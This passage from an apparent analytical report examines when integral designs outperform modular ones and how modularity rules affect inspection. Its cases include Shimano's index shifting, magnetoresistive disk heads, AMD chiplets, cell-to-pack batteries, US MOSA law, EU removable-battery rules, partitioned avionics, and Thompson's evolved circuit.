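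One difficulty is that the hypothesis is mainly about firms, and a firm's structure need not match its product's. A supplier can make a gearbox casing to one carmaker's drawings, and that casing may fit no other car and serve five functions. The Christensen Institute nevertheless describes the car industry as fully modularised because specialised suppliers make nearly every part. Ernst (2004), in *Limits to Modularity*, adopts the management scholar Henry Chesbrough's distinction between technical and market modularity. Technical modularity means a product's parts are separable. Market modularity means independent firms can also supply those parts, which requires shared knowledge, a common language for specifications, tools for checking that a part meets them, and enough capable suppliers.

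The Christensen Institute gives three conditions for a modular interface: the people on both sides must know which properties of a part matter, be able to measure them, and face no unpredictable interactions. A reviewer needs the same three things to approve a module by itself, so a product that fails these conditions will be hard to inspect in pieces even if its parts separate easily.

### Bicycle gears

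Bicycle drivetrains made the clearest switch from modular to integral design. In *The Power of Integrality*, Fixson and Park (2007) reconstructed it from a decade of *Bicycling* magazine, a database of new models, repair manuals and interviews. In the early 1980s, more than 50 firms made drivetrain parts, and over half of them made three or fewer of the six components. A derailleur (the mechanism that moves the chain between sprockets) from the Japanese firm Shimano worked as well with a chain from its rival SunTour as with Shimano's own.

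Bicycle riders used to change gear by moving a lever until the chain ran smoothly. In 1985, Shimano introduced index shifting, in which the lever clicks into a fixed position for each gear. The old system had tolerated badly matched parts because the rider corrected for them by feel. With fixed positions, any mismatch adds up with each click. If each click moves the chain 5 mm and the sprockets are 5.5 mm apart, the chain is 2.5 mm out of place after five clicks. Shimano therefore redesigned the shifter, derailleur, freewheel (the cluster of sprockets) and chain together. By Fixson and Park's count, the number of components that contributed to changing gear rose from two to four, then to five in 1989, when a new freewheel that let riders change gear while pedalling hard also required a matching hub.

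None of the four redesigned parts worked with other firms' components. SunTour, Campagnolo and Sachs/Huret responded between 1986 and 1987 with their own indexed systems, which were also incompatible with one another. The table gives shares of the bicycle models on sale in the United States.

| | 1985 | 1988 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Road bicycles with Shimano's indexed system** | 3% | 51% | 57% |
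| **Road bicycles with all six parts from one firm** | 13% | 39% | 94% |
| **Mountain bicycles with Shimano's indexed system** | 0% | 77% | 78% |
| **Mountain bicycles with all six parts from one firm** | 7% | 47% | 94% |

Fixson and Park identify three ways the new design hurt competitors. Firms that made complete drivetrains had to compete on the performance of the whole system. Firms that made only one or two parts lost most of the products their parts could fit. The firms that remained took several years to close the gap, because they could not easily tell where Shimano's advantage came from.

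The timing fits the performance-shortfall hypothesis well. Mountain bicycles were just becoming popular, and riders on rough ground particularly wanted to change gear without taking a hand off the handlebar. Shimano had launched the system on road bicycles, but its share grew faster in mountain bicycles.

It is less clear that the better performance required an integral design. Index shifting requires the parts to match in a few dimensions, such as how far each click pulls the cable and how far apart the sprockets are. In principle, the industry could have published those dimensions as a standard, and other firms later sold chains and sprockets that worked with Shimano's shifters. Fixson and Park's measurements show that the physical strength of the connections hardly changed and the parts were as easy to take apart as before, while compatibility between firms collapsed. Some of what they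 call integrality was therefore a private standard, which a modularity rule could have opened to others without making gears work worse. But a standard that fixed the 1985 dimensions might have obstructed the new freewheel of 1989.

### Disk drives

The disk drive industry moved first towards modular supply and then, for a time, away from it. Large integrated firms led the industry in its early years. According to Christensen's 1993 history, *Rigid disk drive industry*, they kept developing better components for their biggest customers and overlooked new markets for drives with a different architecture. Newer firms served those markets, improved quickly, and eventually took over the established ones. Many of these newer firms bought their parts. In 1992, IBM and Seagate made most of the basic parts of their drives, while Conner Peripherals and most other manufacturers relied on subcontractors,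 according to StorageNewsletter's *History (1992): Completely Reorganized Disk Head Market*.

The head, which reads and writes data on the spinning disk, upset this arrangement. Until 1990, one coil of wire did both jobs. As *Magnetoresistive heads* explains, the strength of the signal it read depended on the magnetism of each stored bit, the number of turns in the coil and the speed of the disk. Engineers could add only so many turns and spin the disk only so fast, so as the bits shrank, noise began to drown out the signal. A magnetoresistive head instead reads with a tiny resistor whose resistance changes with the magnetic field. StorageNewsletter reported that this kind of head could raise a disk's capacity by 50%.

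To use the new head, engineers had to adjust the head, disk, electronics and control software to one another. The head needed separate elements for reading and writing, and the sideways distance between their paths changes as the arm swings across the disk, so the system that positions the arm has to correct for it. If the resistor touches a bump on the disk, friction heats the resistor and produces a false signal, so the smoothness of the disk and the electronics that interpret the signal matter more than before.

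Henry Chesbrough and Ken Kusunoki used this episode to illustrate the "modularity trap" in a chapter of that name published around 2000. A firm organised around buying interchangeable parts gradually loses the knowledge of how the parts affect one another. When a new technology arrives and nobody yet knows how its parts interact, the firm can't redesign them together or tell its suppliers what to make. Chesbrough's later chapter, *Towards a dynamics of modularity* (2005), adds that firms find it hard to adapt even once their organisation no longer suits the technology, because earlier choices constrain later ones. *How Do Firms Compete When Faced with Architectural Changes?* (Nakagawa, 2006), a study of optical disc makers, describes the reverse, an "integrity trap" for firms whose knowledge suits integral designs when the architecture becomes modular.

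IBM introduced the magnetoresistive head in 1990. For several years it was the only firm to make the heads in volume, and it used them only in its own drives. The rest of the industry began using them only in 1996, according to *Magnetoresistive heads*, although the Computer History Museum's *1990* records that Fujitsu, Hitachi and Hewlett-Packard had developed their own by 1994. StorageNewsletter reported that when IBM decided to sell heads to competitors, it expected no sales before the last quarter of 1997, because customers would need a long evaluation to integrate the heads into their drives. Because of this integration work, Conner's old suppliers could not simply have sent it a better head.

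Integration alone was not enough for success, however. Seagate made its own heads and had mastered the new technology, but it had not released any drives that used it by the time IBM was fitting it to every drive it sold. IBM's very large research organisation might also have given it a long lead in any new component, even one that fitted easily into a drive. The advantage also did not last. By 1997, independent suppliers such as TDK and Yamaha were selling magnetoresistive heads, so manufacturers were already becoming able to buy the technology that had favoured joint design.

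The industry's two switches are hard to reconcile with the hypothesis unless one specifies the measure of performance. The newer firms in Christensen's history won even though their drives stored less data, because buyers of small computers cared more about a drive's physical size. IBM's head mattered to buyers who needed more capacity. At any given time, some of an industry's customers may need more of one kind of performance while others have more of it than they need.

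### Processors and Whitney's prediction

Whitney predicted in 2005 that chips would become less modular as their power rose, because heat and other side effects would couple their parts. Ernst's interviews in 2002 and 2003 with people at 60 companies and 15 research institutions in chip design had already provided some evidence for this. He found that putting whole systems on one chip had made the interactions between circuits so complex that firms could no longer specify modules unambiguously, and that checking designs took up 60 to 70% of the time spent on hardware design.

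The main trend since then has been the opposite. Many processors now consist of chiplets, small chips made separately and joined in one package. AMD's first server processor of this kind, released in 2017, had four identical chiplets with eight cores each. AMD's engineers compared it with a hypothetical single chip with the same 32 cores, and Naffziger and colleagues reported the result in *Pioneering Chiplet Technology and Design for the AMD EPYC and Ryzen Processor Families* (2021).

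| | Four chiplets | Hypothetical single chip |
|---|---|---|
| **Area of silicon** | 852 mm² | 777 mm² |
| **Relative cost** | 0.59 | 1 |

The chiplets needed about 10% more silicon, mostly for the links between them and for circuits that each had to duplicate. They still cost 41% less because of defects. If a factory leaves *D* defects per unit of area at random, the share of chips of area *A* that have none is

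e^(−*DA*).

At an illustrative rate of one defect per 10 cm², 46% of the large chips and 81% of the chiplets would work. The factory would use 777/0.46 ≈ 1,690 mm² of silicon for each working single-chip processor and 852/0.81 ≈ 1,050 mm² for each working set of four chiplets. The chiplet design would therefore use 38% less silicon, which is close to AMD's estimate.

The links also use energy and add delay. AMD estimated that sending one bit between chiplets takes about 2 picojoules. Six links, each carrying 42.6 gigabytes per second, would therefore use about 4 watts, or a little over 2% of the processor's 180 watts, not counting the circuits that route the data. The delay was more serious. A core took about 90 nanoseconds to fetch data from memory attached to its own chiplet, and about 141 from memory attached to another. With data spread evenly across all four chiplets' memory, the average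 was 128.

In its next generation, AMD put only cores on eight chiplets and used a ninth for memory and all other connections. This design is closer to Ulrich's definition of a modular product, since each kind of chiplet has its own function. It also cut the average delay to 104 nanoseconds. The nine chiplets had a total area of about 1,000 mm², but the machines that print circuits can expose only about 858 mm² at once, so AMD could hardly have made the same circuits as one piece. Requiring chiplets would have carried no penalty in such a case, because the best manufacturable design was already divided.

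The trend also continued as power increased. By 2024, AMD's largest server processors used up to 500 watts, nearly three times as much as in 2017, and had as many as 17 chiplets instead of four. This was possible partly because, at about the time Whitney was writing, designers began adding more cores instead of continuing to raise the frequency of a single core. Cores need to communicate with one another far less than the circuits inside each core do, so the boundaries between cores were natural places to divide a processor into chiplets.

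Whitney was right about the coupling itself, which has grown. All the chiplets in a package share one power supply and one cooler, so a busy chiplet can force the others to slow down. In 2022, AMD stacked extra memory on top of the cores of a desktop processor. The memory made many games run faster, but it trapped heat, and the processor's top frequency fell from 4.7 to 4.5 gigahertz. In 2024, AMD put the memory underneath instead, so the cores were next to the cooler, and raised the frequency again.

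Designers have also been moving parts closer together where the links between them limit performance. For a laptop processor announced in 2025, AMD replaced its long-distance links between chiplets with dense, short parallel wires, which reduced delay and power use but required the chiplets to sit side by side. The same processor exchanges data with its memory so quickly that Framework, a company known for laptops with replaceable parts, soldered the memory to the board of its desktop computer. Framework's chief executive, Nirav Patel, said that AMD's engineers had tried to make removable memory work but found that the signals would not be reliable enough. Framework's business depends on modularity, so its decision is unusually good evidence that the penalty of removable memory was decisive for this product.

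Intel moved to an integral design and then back to a modular one. In 2024, it put the memory of its Lunar Lake laptop chip inside the processor's package, and claimed that this cut the power needed to drive the memory connection by up to 40%. It returned to separate memory in the next design, after its chief executive complained that buying the memory and including it in the price reduced profit margins. Whitney's 2004 lecture slides had suggested that integral designs may favour technical performance and modular ones business performance, and Intel's return to separate memory is a fair example of a firm choosing business performance.

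Most chiplets are technically modular, but a manufacturer still can't generally buy one company's chiplet and fit it beside another's. Computer firms founded a consortium in 2022 to standardise the links between chiplets. For now, chiplets give a reviewer convenient places to divide and test a processor, but few opportunities to replace a suspect part with one from a trusted source.

### Electric-car batteries

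Many analysts expected electric cars to make the car industry more modular, bringing in new entrants and shifting much of the profit to battery manufacturers. *Revisiting Disruption* (Jacobides, MacDuffie and Tae, 2023) examines this forecast. However, manufacturers have been removing modules from inside the battery.

An electric car's battery traditionally has three levels. A cell is the smallest unit that stores energy. Several cells go in a module, which has its own housing and connectors, and the modules go in a pack with the cooling system and electronics. The first Nissan Leaf, sold from 2010, had 192 cells in 48 modules of four. A mechanic could replace one faulty module and keep the other 47.

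Battery cells are grouped into modules and modules into a pack, and each level adds material that stores no energy. In *From Cell to Battery System in BEVs* (2020), Löbberding and colleagues traced this loss in 25 electric cars sold between 2010 and 2019. Over the decade, the packs' energy per kilogram improved more than their energy per litre, which suggested that better packing was the next opportunity.

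The new arrangement is usually called "cell-to-pack" because the cells go straight into the pack. BYD's Blade battery, introduced in 2020, has long, thin cells that lie across the pack and stiffen it. The cells therefore do part of the job of the housings that BYD removed, so the design uses function sharing as well as tighter packing. In a conventional pack, the cells take up about 40% of the volume. BYD put the figure for the Blade at over 60%, and its larger rival CATL claimed 72% for a pack it announced in 2022.

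Gorsch and colleagues (2025) took apart a Blade cell and one of Tesla's large cylindrical cells, in *Contrasting a BYD Blade prismatic cell and Tesla 4680 cylindrical cell*, and their measurements show why the gain mattered so much to BYD. The Blade cell stores 355 watt-hours per litre and the Tesla cell 643, mainly because BYD uses a cheaper material, lithium iron phosphate. Combining these figures with the packing shares gives the energy in a litre of the finished pack:

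| Cell | Cells fill 40% of the pack | Cells fill 60% of the pack |
|---|---|---|
| **BYD Blade** | 142 Wh | 213 Wh |
| **Tesla 4680** | 257 Wh | 386 Wh |

Without modules, a 300-litre pack of the cheaper cells would hold 64 kilowatt-hours instead of 43. This 50% gain from packing alone closes about 60% of the gap between the Blade cells and the Tesla cells in a conventional pack. For a small car with limited room under the floor, it could turn an inadequate range into an acceptable one, as the hypothesis would predict.

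The packing shares come from manufacturers and are hard to compare, since each firm decides what to count as part of the pack. BYD also changed the shape of the cells when it removed the modules. A pack with the same long cells in a few large modules might achieve much of the gain, so module boundaries may account for less of the penalty than the figures suggest.

Repair has become harder. Reuters reported in 2023 that insurers were writing off low-mileage electric cars after minor damage to the battery, which can account for up to half of a car's price. Sandy Munro, an engineer whose firm takes cars apart for the industry, told Reuters that Tesla's structural pack, whose cells are fixed in hard foam, could not be repaired at all. A manufacturer could in principle remove the modules without using foam or glue, by bolting in individual cells, but these packs are light and stiff largely because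 the cells are stuck firmly together.

Losing the ability to replace a single module matters a little less than it seems. A new module in an old pack has more capacity than its neighbours, but the weakest cells in a series chain limit the rest, so the pack as a whole improves only a little. An integral pack also has fewer joints that can fail. In most cars the pack itself is still a module, which a garage can unbolt and replace. Some manufacturers have begun to integrate the pack into the car's body too. In BYD's Seal, from 2022, the lid of the battery is also the floor of the car.

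The next few years may test the hypothesis. If cells improve until nearly every car has more range than its owner needs, tighter packing will be worth less, and the hypothesis predicts that manufacturers will start to bring back modules or some other way to repair part of a pack.

### The blended wing body

The airliner industry has not yet switched to the blended wing body, which merges an aircraft's cabin and wings, despite a large projected gain. *Design of the Blended Wing Body Subsonic Transport* (2004), by Robert Liebeck, one of the concept's designers, gives a better comparison than Boeing's with the Airbus A380, described earlier. His team designed both a blended wing body and a conventional airliner for 800 passengers and a range of 7,000 nautical miles (13,000 km), and assumed the same engine technology and composite materials for both.

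| | Blended wing body | Tube and wing |
|---|---|---|
| **Weight at take-off** | 373 tonnes | 440 tonnes |
| **Fuel burned** | 97 tonnes | 133 tonnes |
| **Lift divided by drag** | 23 | 19 |

In the design study, the blended wing body burned 27% less fuel. Both designs used the same technology, so most of this difference should come from the shape. But the figure is an estimate by people who favoured the concept, and its least certain part is the weight of a structure that nobody has built. A round tube resists cabin pressure purely by stretching, like a balloon. The flatter walls of a blended wing body also have to resist bending, and Liebeck put the resulting stress at roughly ten times that in a tube.

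Airlines also value some of the conventional design's modularity. A manufacturer can lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers without redesigning the wing. Liebeck's team proposed widening the blended wing body instead, and expected aircraft for 200 to 600 passengers to share many parts, so the integral design could still allow a family of models.

NASA and Boeing flew a small, remotely controlled blended wing body from 2007 to 2013. The flights showed that a pilot could control the shape, but not how much fuel an airliner would save. In 2023, the US Air Force chose the Californian company JetZero to build a full-sized demonstrator, which the company planned to fly in 2027. JetZero has claimed fuel savings of up to 50% for its airliner, though it is comparing a future aircraft with older ones. As of 2026, no blended wing body carries airline passengers.

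This history counts against a simple reading of the hypothesis. A performance shortfall may be necessary for an integral design to take over, but it isn't sufficient. Fuel is one of an airline's largest costs, so airlines have always wanted more efficient aircraft than they could buy, but they have flown tube-and-wing aircraft throughout the jet age. A new shape requires billions of dollars before the first sale, new evidence that passengers can quickly escape a wide cabin with few windows, and airport gates that fit it.

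### Why the histories don't settle the question

In most of these cases, several things changed at once. SunTour's patent on an excellent derailleur mechanism expired in 1984, and Shimano used the mechanism in its indexed system the next year. Some of the improvement riders noticed may therefore have come from a better component. Fixson and Park themselves credit Shimano's timing and its decision to give dealers the special tools and training for free.

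Fixson and Park looked for other explanations for the rise in single-firm bicycles. They counted advertising pages in *Bicycling* and found no clear difference between the three leading firms, and all three sold parts across the range of prices. But list prices would not show a discount for buying a complete set. SRAM, a small American competitor, sued Shimano in 1990, alleging that it in effect gave bicycle manufacturers 10% off if they fitted only Shimano drivetrains. The two firms settled out of court the following year. If the allegation was true, Shimano's market power explains part of the rise. Fixson and Park also give no measurements of how well each firm's gears worked, so their evidence that the integral system performed better is largely its sales.

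The same circularity affects the hypothesis as a whole. An observer can always conclude that buyers wanted more performance if an integral product wins, or that they already had enough if a modular one does. Every's *Disrupting Disruption Pt. 2* discusses an objection from the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that products ever become good enough for many customers. Some people keep paying for a smoother phone long after cheaper phones meet every need they could list. To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to measure what buyers lacked before the switch, for example by asking what they would pay for another hour of battery life, and then see which design won.

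Two of Shimano's own launches come close to such a test. In the early 1980s, a few years before index shifting, the firm launched another set of incompatible parts, designed to reduce air resistance. Most cyclists saw little value in the improvement, and Shimano went back to interchangeable components. The integral design won only when it offered something riders wanted, and many other explanations can be ruled out because the firm and the kind of product were the same both times. However, Shimano had made dealers pay for the special tools the first time, and Fixson and Park believe that this also put dealers off.

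## Laws and contracts that require modular designs

Shimano, AMD and BYD chose their own architectures, but governments sometimes restrict that choice. US law requires modular weapons, EU law requires removable batteries, and aviation regulators require proof that programs sharing an aircraft's computer cannot disrupt one another. The aviation rules exist mainly to help people check a design, while the other two are meant to make upgrades cheaper and products last longer.

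### The modular open systems approach

The US Defense Department often buys weapons that only the original contractor can upgrade or maintain. Its remedy is the modular open systems approach (MOSA), in which a weapon consists of separable components whose interfaces other companies can use. The main law, section 4401 of Title 10 of the US Code, requires major defence acquisition programmes approved since January 2019 to use MOSA "to the maximum extent practicable". In 2021, Congress extended the requirement to all other defence acquisition programmes.

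The law defines an interface as a shared boundary with certain physical, logical and functional characteristics. Its examples include electrical, mechanical, data and software elements but not heat, though the list is open-ended.

A "modular system" is a weapon or component that can run without another specific component running at the same time, can communicate through interfaces, and can work as a separable module in different combinations. This definition does not require what Ulrich called a de-coupled interface, which lets engineers change one component without changing its neighbours. The Department of Defense's web page on the policy, *Modular Open Systems Approach*, comes closer to Ulrich because it calls for a "loosely coupled" structure.

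For planning documents, a note to the law requires programmes to treat a component as a modular system if it meets similar tests and also has its own line in the contract. A contractor that sells two components as one item might therefore avoid the requirement, even if the components are easy to separate.

Under the U.S. Code, the officer in charge of each programme determines its "desired modularity". Before a major programme can enter full development, a senior official must also make a written finding under the Code's *Requirement to Address Modular Open System Approach in Program Capabilities Development*. This official, usually the head of acquisition for the service that wants the weapon quickly, must find either that the programme has clearly defined interfaces and has arranged to obtain the necessary intellectual property rights, or that a modular open system approach is not practicable.

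Programmes don't have to make every interface open, because managing thousands of open interfaces would be impractical. They are supposed to choose boundaries around parts that are likely to change, that fail often or that need to work with other systems. A rule meant for inspection would instead put the boundaries around the parts that are hardest to understand or could do the most harm.

### What auditors found

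The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed 20 weapons programmes in January 2025. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, 14 of them reported using a modular open systems approach (MOSA) to some extent, including five of the nine major programmes and nine of the 11 on a faster track for prototypes and urgent needs.

None of the 20 could show a formal analysis of MOSA's costs and benefits. The department's policy didn't explicitly require one, and officials knew of no accepted method. They could produce only two analyses, one by a consultant, which nobody had validated, and one from a graduate programme.

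Many plans also left out basic information. Only four programmes specified the minimum set of major components when they invited contractors to bid. The Navy's strategy for its Constellation frigate described general MOSA principles but not the major components the programme was responsible for. GAO had found in 2023 that programmes did not consistently plan to verify their modular designs before key decisions such as starting production. The fact that 14 programmes said they used MOSA therefore gives little idea of how modular their weapons are.

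The programmes that decided against MOSA mostly gave reasons of cost and time:

| Programme | Reason for not using MOSA |
|---|---|
| **New radar for the B-52 bomber** | $40–60 million to modify a radar already in production, plus extra time |
| **Navy anti-radar missile** | Too little funding and time |
| **Navy hypersonic missile** | Urgent schedule, and an existing main section that was not modular |
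| **Weather satellites** | Too costly to upgrade two satellites after launch |

None of these reasons concerns weight, size, power or speed. This is weak evidence that the physical penalty is small, because GAO did not measure any of the four and programmes could choose their own boundaries. They could therefore avoid the places where a boundary would add the most weight.

The type of weapon does not explain the decisions either. At least three of the 14 programmes that used MOSA were for missiles, whose tight limits on size and weight might be expected to make their designers the most reluctant. Three of the six programmes that rejected it were also for missiles.

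Two of these missiles are nearly the same weapon, but one has a proprietary design and the other a modular one. The Air Force's Stand-in Attack Weapon modifies the proprietary design of the Navy's anti-radar missile, the AARGM-ER. Its managers first proposed only to repackage the Navy's systems to fit inside an F-35A, but their superiors refused and ordered them to use a standard modular architecture for air-launched weapons. GAO reports that officials expect this to add time and cost now and save both later, but it gives no figures for either and does not compare the missiles' range, weight or speed.

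Congress has asked about lost performance at least once. The 2021 law ordered a test of software that translates between incompatible interfaces so that systems can communicate without sharing a standard. The U.S. Code required evaluators to determine whether the software caused "any substantial performance loss in communication", but not to assess the weight or size of a modular weapon.

Examples of completed replacements are harder to find than plans for them. The department's cost analysts told GAO that open systems had saved money and added flexibility in upgrades to the P-8A patrol aircraft and to submarine combat systems. The submarine case is the best established. Since the late 1990s, the Navy has regularly replaced the processors and software behind the sonar on its existing submarines with newer commercial technology.

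### More pressure, but no more measurement

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2025) made 14 recommendations in January 2025. By August 2026, its online record listed three as implemented. In a February 2025 guidebook, the Defense Department told programmes to analyse costs and benefits but gave them no method for doing so. In June 2026, a representative said the department was not working on such a method. The department also planned to stop setting MOSA requirements in policy and instead have its leaders make clear that they expected every programme to use MOSA.

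Until Congress changed the law in December 2025, the military departments had to favour widely supported industry standards for major interfaces. The amended section of the U.S. Code, *Requirements Relating to Availability of Major System Interfaces*, instead requires them to make sure that interfaces are adequately defined and come with the documents another company needs to fit its own module. This probably makes it easier to use an interface that belongs to one contractor. A reviewer could still learn from the documents what is supposed to pass between modules, but might find fewer trusted suppliers of a replacement part.

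The Army has gone furthest in requiring modular designs. Its directive of 24 August 2026 covers new and existing programmes of any value (ExecutiveGov, *Driscoll Issues Army Directive on Modular System Interfaces*). Contractors must provide documented software interfaces, may not use proprietary data formats that prevent integration, and may not withdraw an interface without supplying an equal or better one. In October, acting Army secretary Adam Telle called open architecture "non-negotiable" in all future purchases (MeriTalk, *Army Makes Open Architecture Non-Negotiable for Future Equipment Purchases*, 2026). In *US Army to prioritize plug-and-play features in spending on new weapons* (December 2026), Adamowski linked the Army's policy to lessons from the war in Ukraine.

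Most of the directive's detailed requirements concern data, where the physical penalty of modularity should be smallest. The Army's experience will therefore provide little evidence about the penalty for separating an engine from its cooling system.

### Removable batteries in the European Union

The EU's 2023 Batteries Regulation is narrower. From 18 February 2027, Article 11 requires most products with portable batteries to have batteries that users can remove and replace using commonly available tools. Manufacturers may not make users apply heat or solvents or buy special tools. They must sell spare batteries for at least five years after the last unit of a model goes on the market, and may not use software to block compatible ones. The rule applies to the whole battery, so manufacturers can still use an integral design for the cells inside.

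This is easier to enforce than MOSA because an inspector can simply try to change the battery. It also leaves less room for argument about what is practicable, since the regulation lists its exemptions:

| Product | What the regulation allows |
|---|---|
| **Washable appliances used mainly in wet conditions** | Replacement only by independent professionals, if safety requires it |
| **Some medical imaging, radiotherapy and diagnostic devices** | Replacement only by independent professionals |
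| **Products that need continuous power and a permanent connection to the battery, for safety or to protect data** | No requirement for users to be able to replace it |

Phones and tablets have their own rules, in an ecodesign regulation that has applied since June 2025. Normally, a person with no training must be able to replace the battery using basic or supplied tools. A manufacturer can instead leave the job to professional repairers if the battery keeps at least 83% of its capacity after 500 full charges and 80% after 1,000, and if the device keeps out dust and survives half an hour under a metre of water.

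The exemptions suggest where legislators expected modularity to reduce performance. An electric toothbrush needs a watertight case, and a battery door adds a seal that can leak. In a device that must never lose power, the connector is a possible point of failure. Article 11 does not cover electric-car batteries, in which manufacturers have saved a lot of space by removing modules. The rule for electric bicycles, where space is less critical, is stricter in one respect, because professionals must be able to replace individual cells as well as the whole battery.

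Exemptions also reflect lobbying, and they do not measure how much performance a modular design loses. Samsung's XCover6 Pro, a 2022 phone, survives immersion even though users can remove its battery. But it is thicker than Samsung's Galaxy S22+ from the same year (9.9 mm versus 7.6 mm), and its battery holds less charge (4,050 milliamp-hours versus 4,500). The XCover6 Pro is also built to withstand rough treatment, so the removable battery accounts for only part of the difference.

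Several of the exemptions still let professionals replace the battery, which would be enough for safety reviewers. The option of a longer-lasting battery would suit them less well, because durability does not help a reviewer who needs to take out a suspect part and test it. Durability is a reasonable substitute for replacement if the aim is to keep phones in use, although someone who uses a full charge every day will reach 1,000 charges in under three years.

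A 2025 amendment postponed the regulation's rules on checking battery supply chains, but left Article 11 unchanged. The European Commission can add more exemptions.

### Programs that share an aircraft's computer

Airliners used to have a separate computer, in its own box, for each function. Newer aircraft such as the Airbus A380 and the Boeing 787 use integrated modular avionics, in which many programs run on shared computers. Boeing claimed this saved about 2,000 lb (900 kg) on the 787. The saving comes from function sharing, as in the frameless motorcycle, because one computer does the work of several.

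Sharing would normally make the programs harder to check, since a fault in one could disable another. Engineers prevent this by partitioning the computer. Each program has its own protected memory, like the servers in a microkernel system, and fixed windows of processor time in a repeating schedule. If a program gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only its own window, and the next program starts on time. In a 1999 report for NASA, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, wrote that a partitioned computer should be as good at containing faults as a system in which every program has its own processor and wires.

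Partitioning lets certifiers check much of the system in pieces. Aviation standards require far more evidence for software that could cause a crash than for software that records maintenance data. Without partitions, every program on a shared computer would have to meet the standard for the most critical one. With them, certifiers can assess the computer and operating system first, then assess each program at its own level. If an airline changes the maintenance software, engineers still have to test the complete installation, but they don't have to repeat all the tests on the flight controls.

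The penalty is mostly lost processing time. Suppose the schedule repeats every 20 milliseconds and has eight windows. If each switch between programs takes 50 microseconds, including the time to reload the processor's fast memory, switching uses 0.4 milliseconds, or 2% of each cycle. Idle time is usually a larger loss. Each window has to fit its program's slowest possible run. If a typical run takes 60% of the window, the other 40% goes unused, because a strictly fixed schedule doesn't let another program use it. Data that arrives just after a program's window closes may also have to wait almost 20 milliseconds for that program's next window.

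An aircraft manufacturer can usually make up for this with a faster processor, which adds much less weight than another box. Partitioning keeps most of the weight saved by integrating the hardware and still lets people inspect the software separately. Partitioning works because programs, unlike gears, interact through a few channels that a computer can control.

### Modules in form only

Processors with several cores have weakened that control because programs on different cores run at the same time and compete for the same memory. In 2019, Michael Bechtel and Heechul Yun of the University of Kansas gave one program its own core on a cheap four-core computer and ran programs designed to slow it down on the other cores. The first program took more than 300 times as long to finish, even when the researchers divided the shared fast memory between the cores.

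A certified aircraft computer would have more protection than this one. But each program had its own core and memory, so the arrangement would have met a rule that required only formal separation. European and US aviation regulators now expect developers to identify how programs on different cores can interfere with each other, and to show that each program still finishes on time.

The weapons law is less strict. It requires programmes to verify that interfaces follow a standard or come with the right documents, but a component can meet this requirement and still depend heavily on the components around it. For example, a fighter's radar might slide out of a standard slot and exchange data in a published format. If the aircraft can remove 5 kilowatts of heat from the slot and a new radar produces 8, engineers have to redesign the cooling system before anyone can use the new radar, even though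 it fits the slot and communicates correctly.

The F-35 had a similar problem. As its electronics needed more cooling, the cooling system drew more air from the engine than the engine's designers had planned. GAO reported in 2023 that this was wearing engines out early and would add an estimated $38 billion to maintenance costs over the life of the fleet. A well-documented data interface between the electronics and the rest of the aircraft would not have prevented the extra wear.

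A better rule would set limits on everything that passes between modules, including heat, vibration and electrical noise. Testers would run each module at its limits and check that the modules around it still worked, as aviation regulators ask developers to do with software. Another company could also try to build a replacement module from the interface documents alone.

But making modules truly independent reduces performance more than making them formally independent. To let engineers change the radar freely, the aircraft would need 8 kilowatts of cooling from the start, and 3 kilowatts of that would go unused until the new radar arrived. If a modularity rule seems to reduce performance very little, one likely reason is that it has left the coupling in place. A small performance loss under MOSA would therefore not show that a rule strict enough for safety would also cause only a small loss.

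### Whether upgrades repay the penalty

Defenders of MOSA reply that performance on the day of delivery is the wrong measure of a weapon. The B-52 is almost 70 years old, and the Air Force wants the bomber's new radar to remain useful beyond 2050. In *U.S. Navy investing in MOSA strategies*, Jason Thomas, who leads systems engineering for the Department of the Navy, told McHale (2026) that in war, as in any other competition, the side that adjusts sooner has a better chance of winning. A slightly heavier aircraft with this year's electronics may well beat a lighter one with fifteen-year-old electronics.

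The cost argument is also plausible. GAO estimates that operation and maintenance account for about 70% of a weapon's lifetime cost. If modularity raises the other 30% by a tenth, it adds 3% to the lifetime cost, so saving just over 4% on operation and maintenance would offset the increase. This calculation ignores interest, which makes later savings worth less.

The same reasoning can apply to performance. Suppose an integral sensor system starts out 10% better than a modular one and never changes, while new modules improve the modular one by 3% a year. The modular system takes the lead in the fourth year. If engineers can upgrade the integral system too, even at greater expense, it may stay ahead for much longer.

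The reply is weakest where nobody can upgrade the product, as the managers of the weather satellites pointed out, or where it has to succeed the first time. Managers of the Navy's anti-radar missile told GAO that modularity does little to reduce maintenance costs for a weapon that is used only once, but accepted that it helps when threats change during the years a missile may spend in storage. The Navy and the Air Force will now upgrade closely related missiles, one proprietary and one modular. If they record the cost, delay and performance of each upgrade, they will have much better evidence than either had when it chose its design.

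## Designs made by AI and other automated methods

When a design generator can choose any structure, it often produces an integral design that people struggle to explain. Any advantage such a design has may not come from its integration. In several of the best-known cases, the generator improved one part of a familiar architecture, and in others nobody built a modular version for comparison. When researchers restricted a generator to a few kinds of module, the smallest penalty was about 1%, and in the worst case the mechanism did not work at all.

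### A circuit that used the physics of its chip

The classic example is Thompson's (1997) *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a block of 10 × 10 logic cells on a chip that a computer can rewire. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

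With a 100 kHz clock, a small counter could tell the two waves apart, because the clock ticks 50 times during each high half of the slow wave and 5 times during each high half of the fast one. Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while even the faster tone takes about 100,000 nanoseconds to complete a cycle, and many people thought the task was impossible.

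The algorithm began with 50 random configurations. It loaded each onto the real chip, played five bursts of each tone, and scored the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. It then kept the best configuration and bred 49 new ones from the more successful configurations, with random changes. The best circuit worked perfectly after about 4,100 generations, and the experiment took two to three weeks.

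Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. About half had no wired path to the output. He also had a program fix cells at constant values, one after another, and keep each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells turned out to be necessary, but some of these had no wired path to the output, and fixing one of them still badly impaired the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

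Some cells in one corner of the design had so little effect that holding any one of them fixed made no measurable difference, but holding them all fixed clearly did. An inspector who tested them one at a time would have concluded that none was needed.

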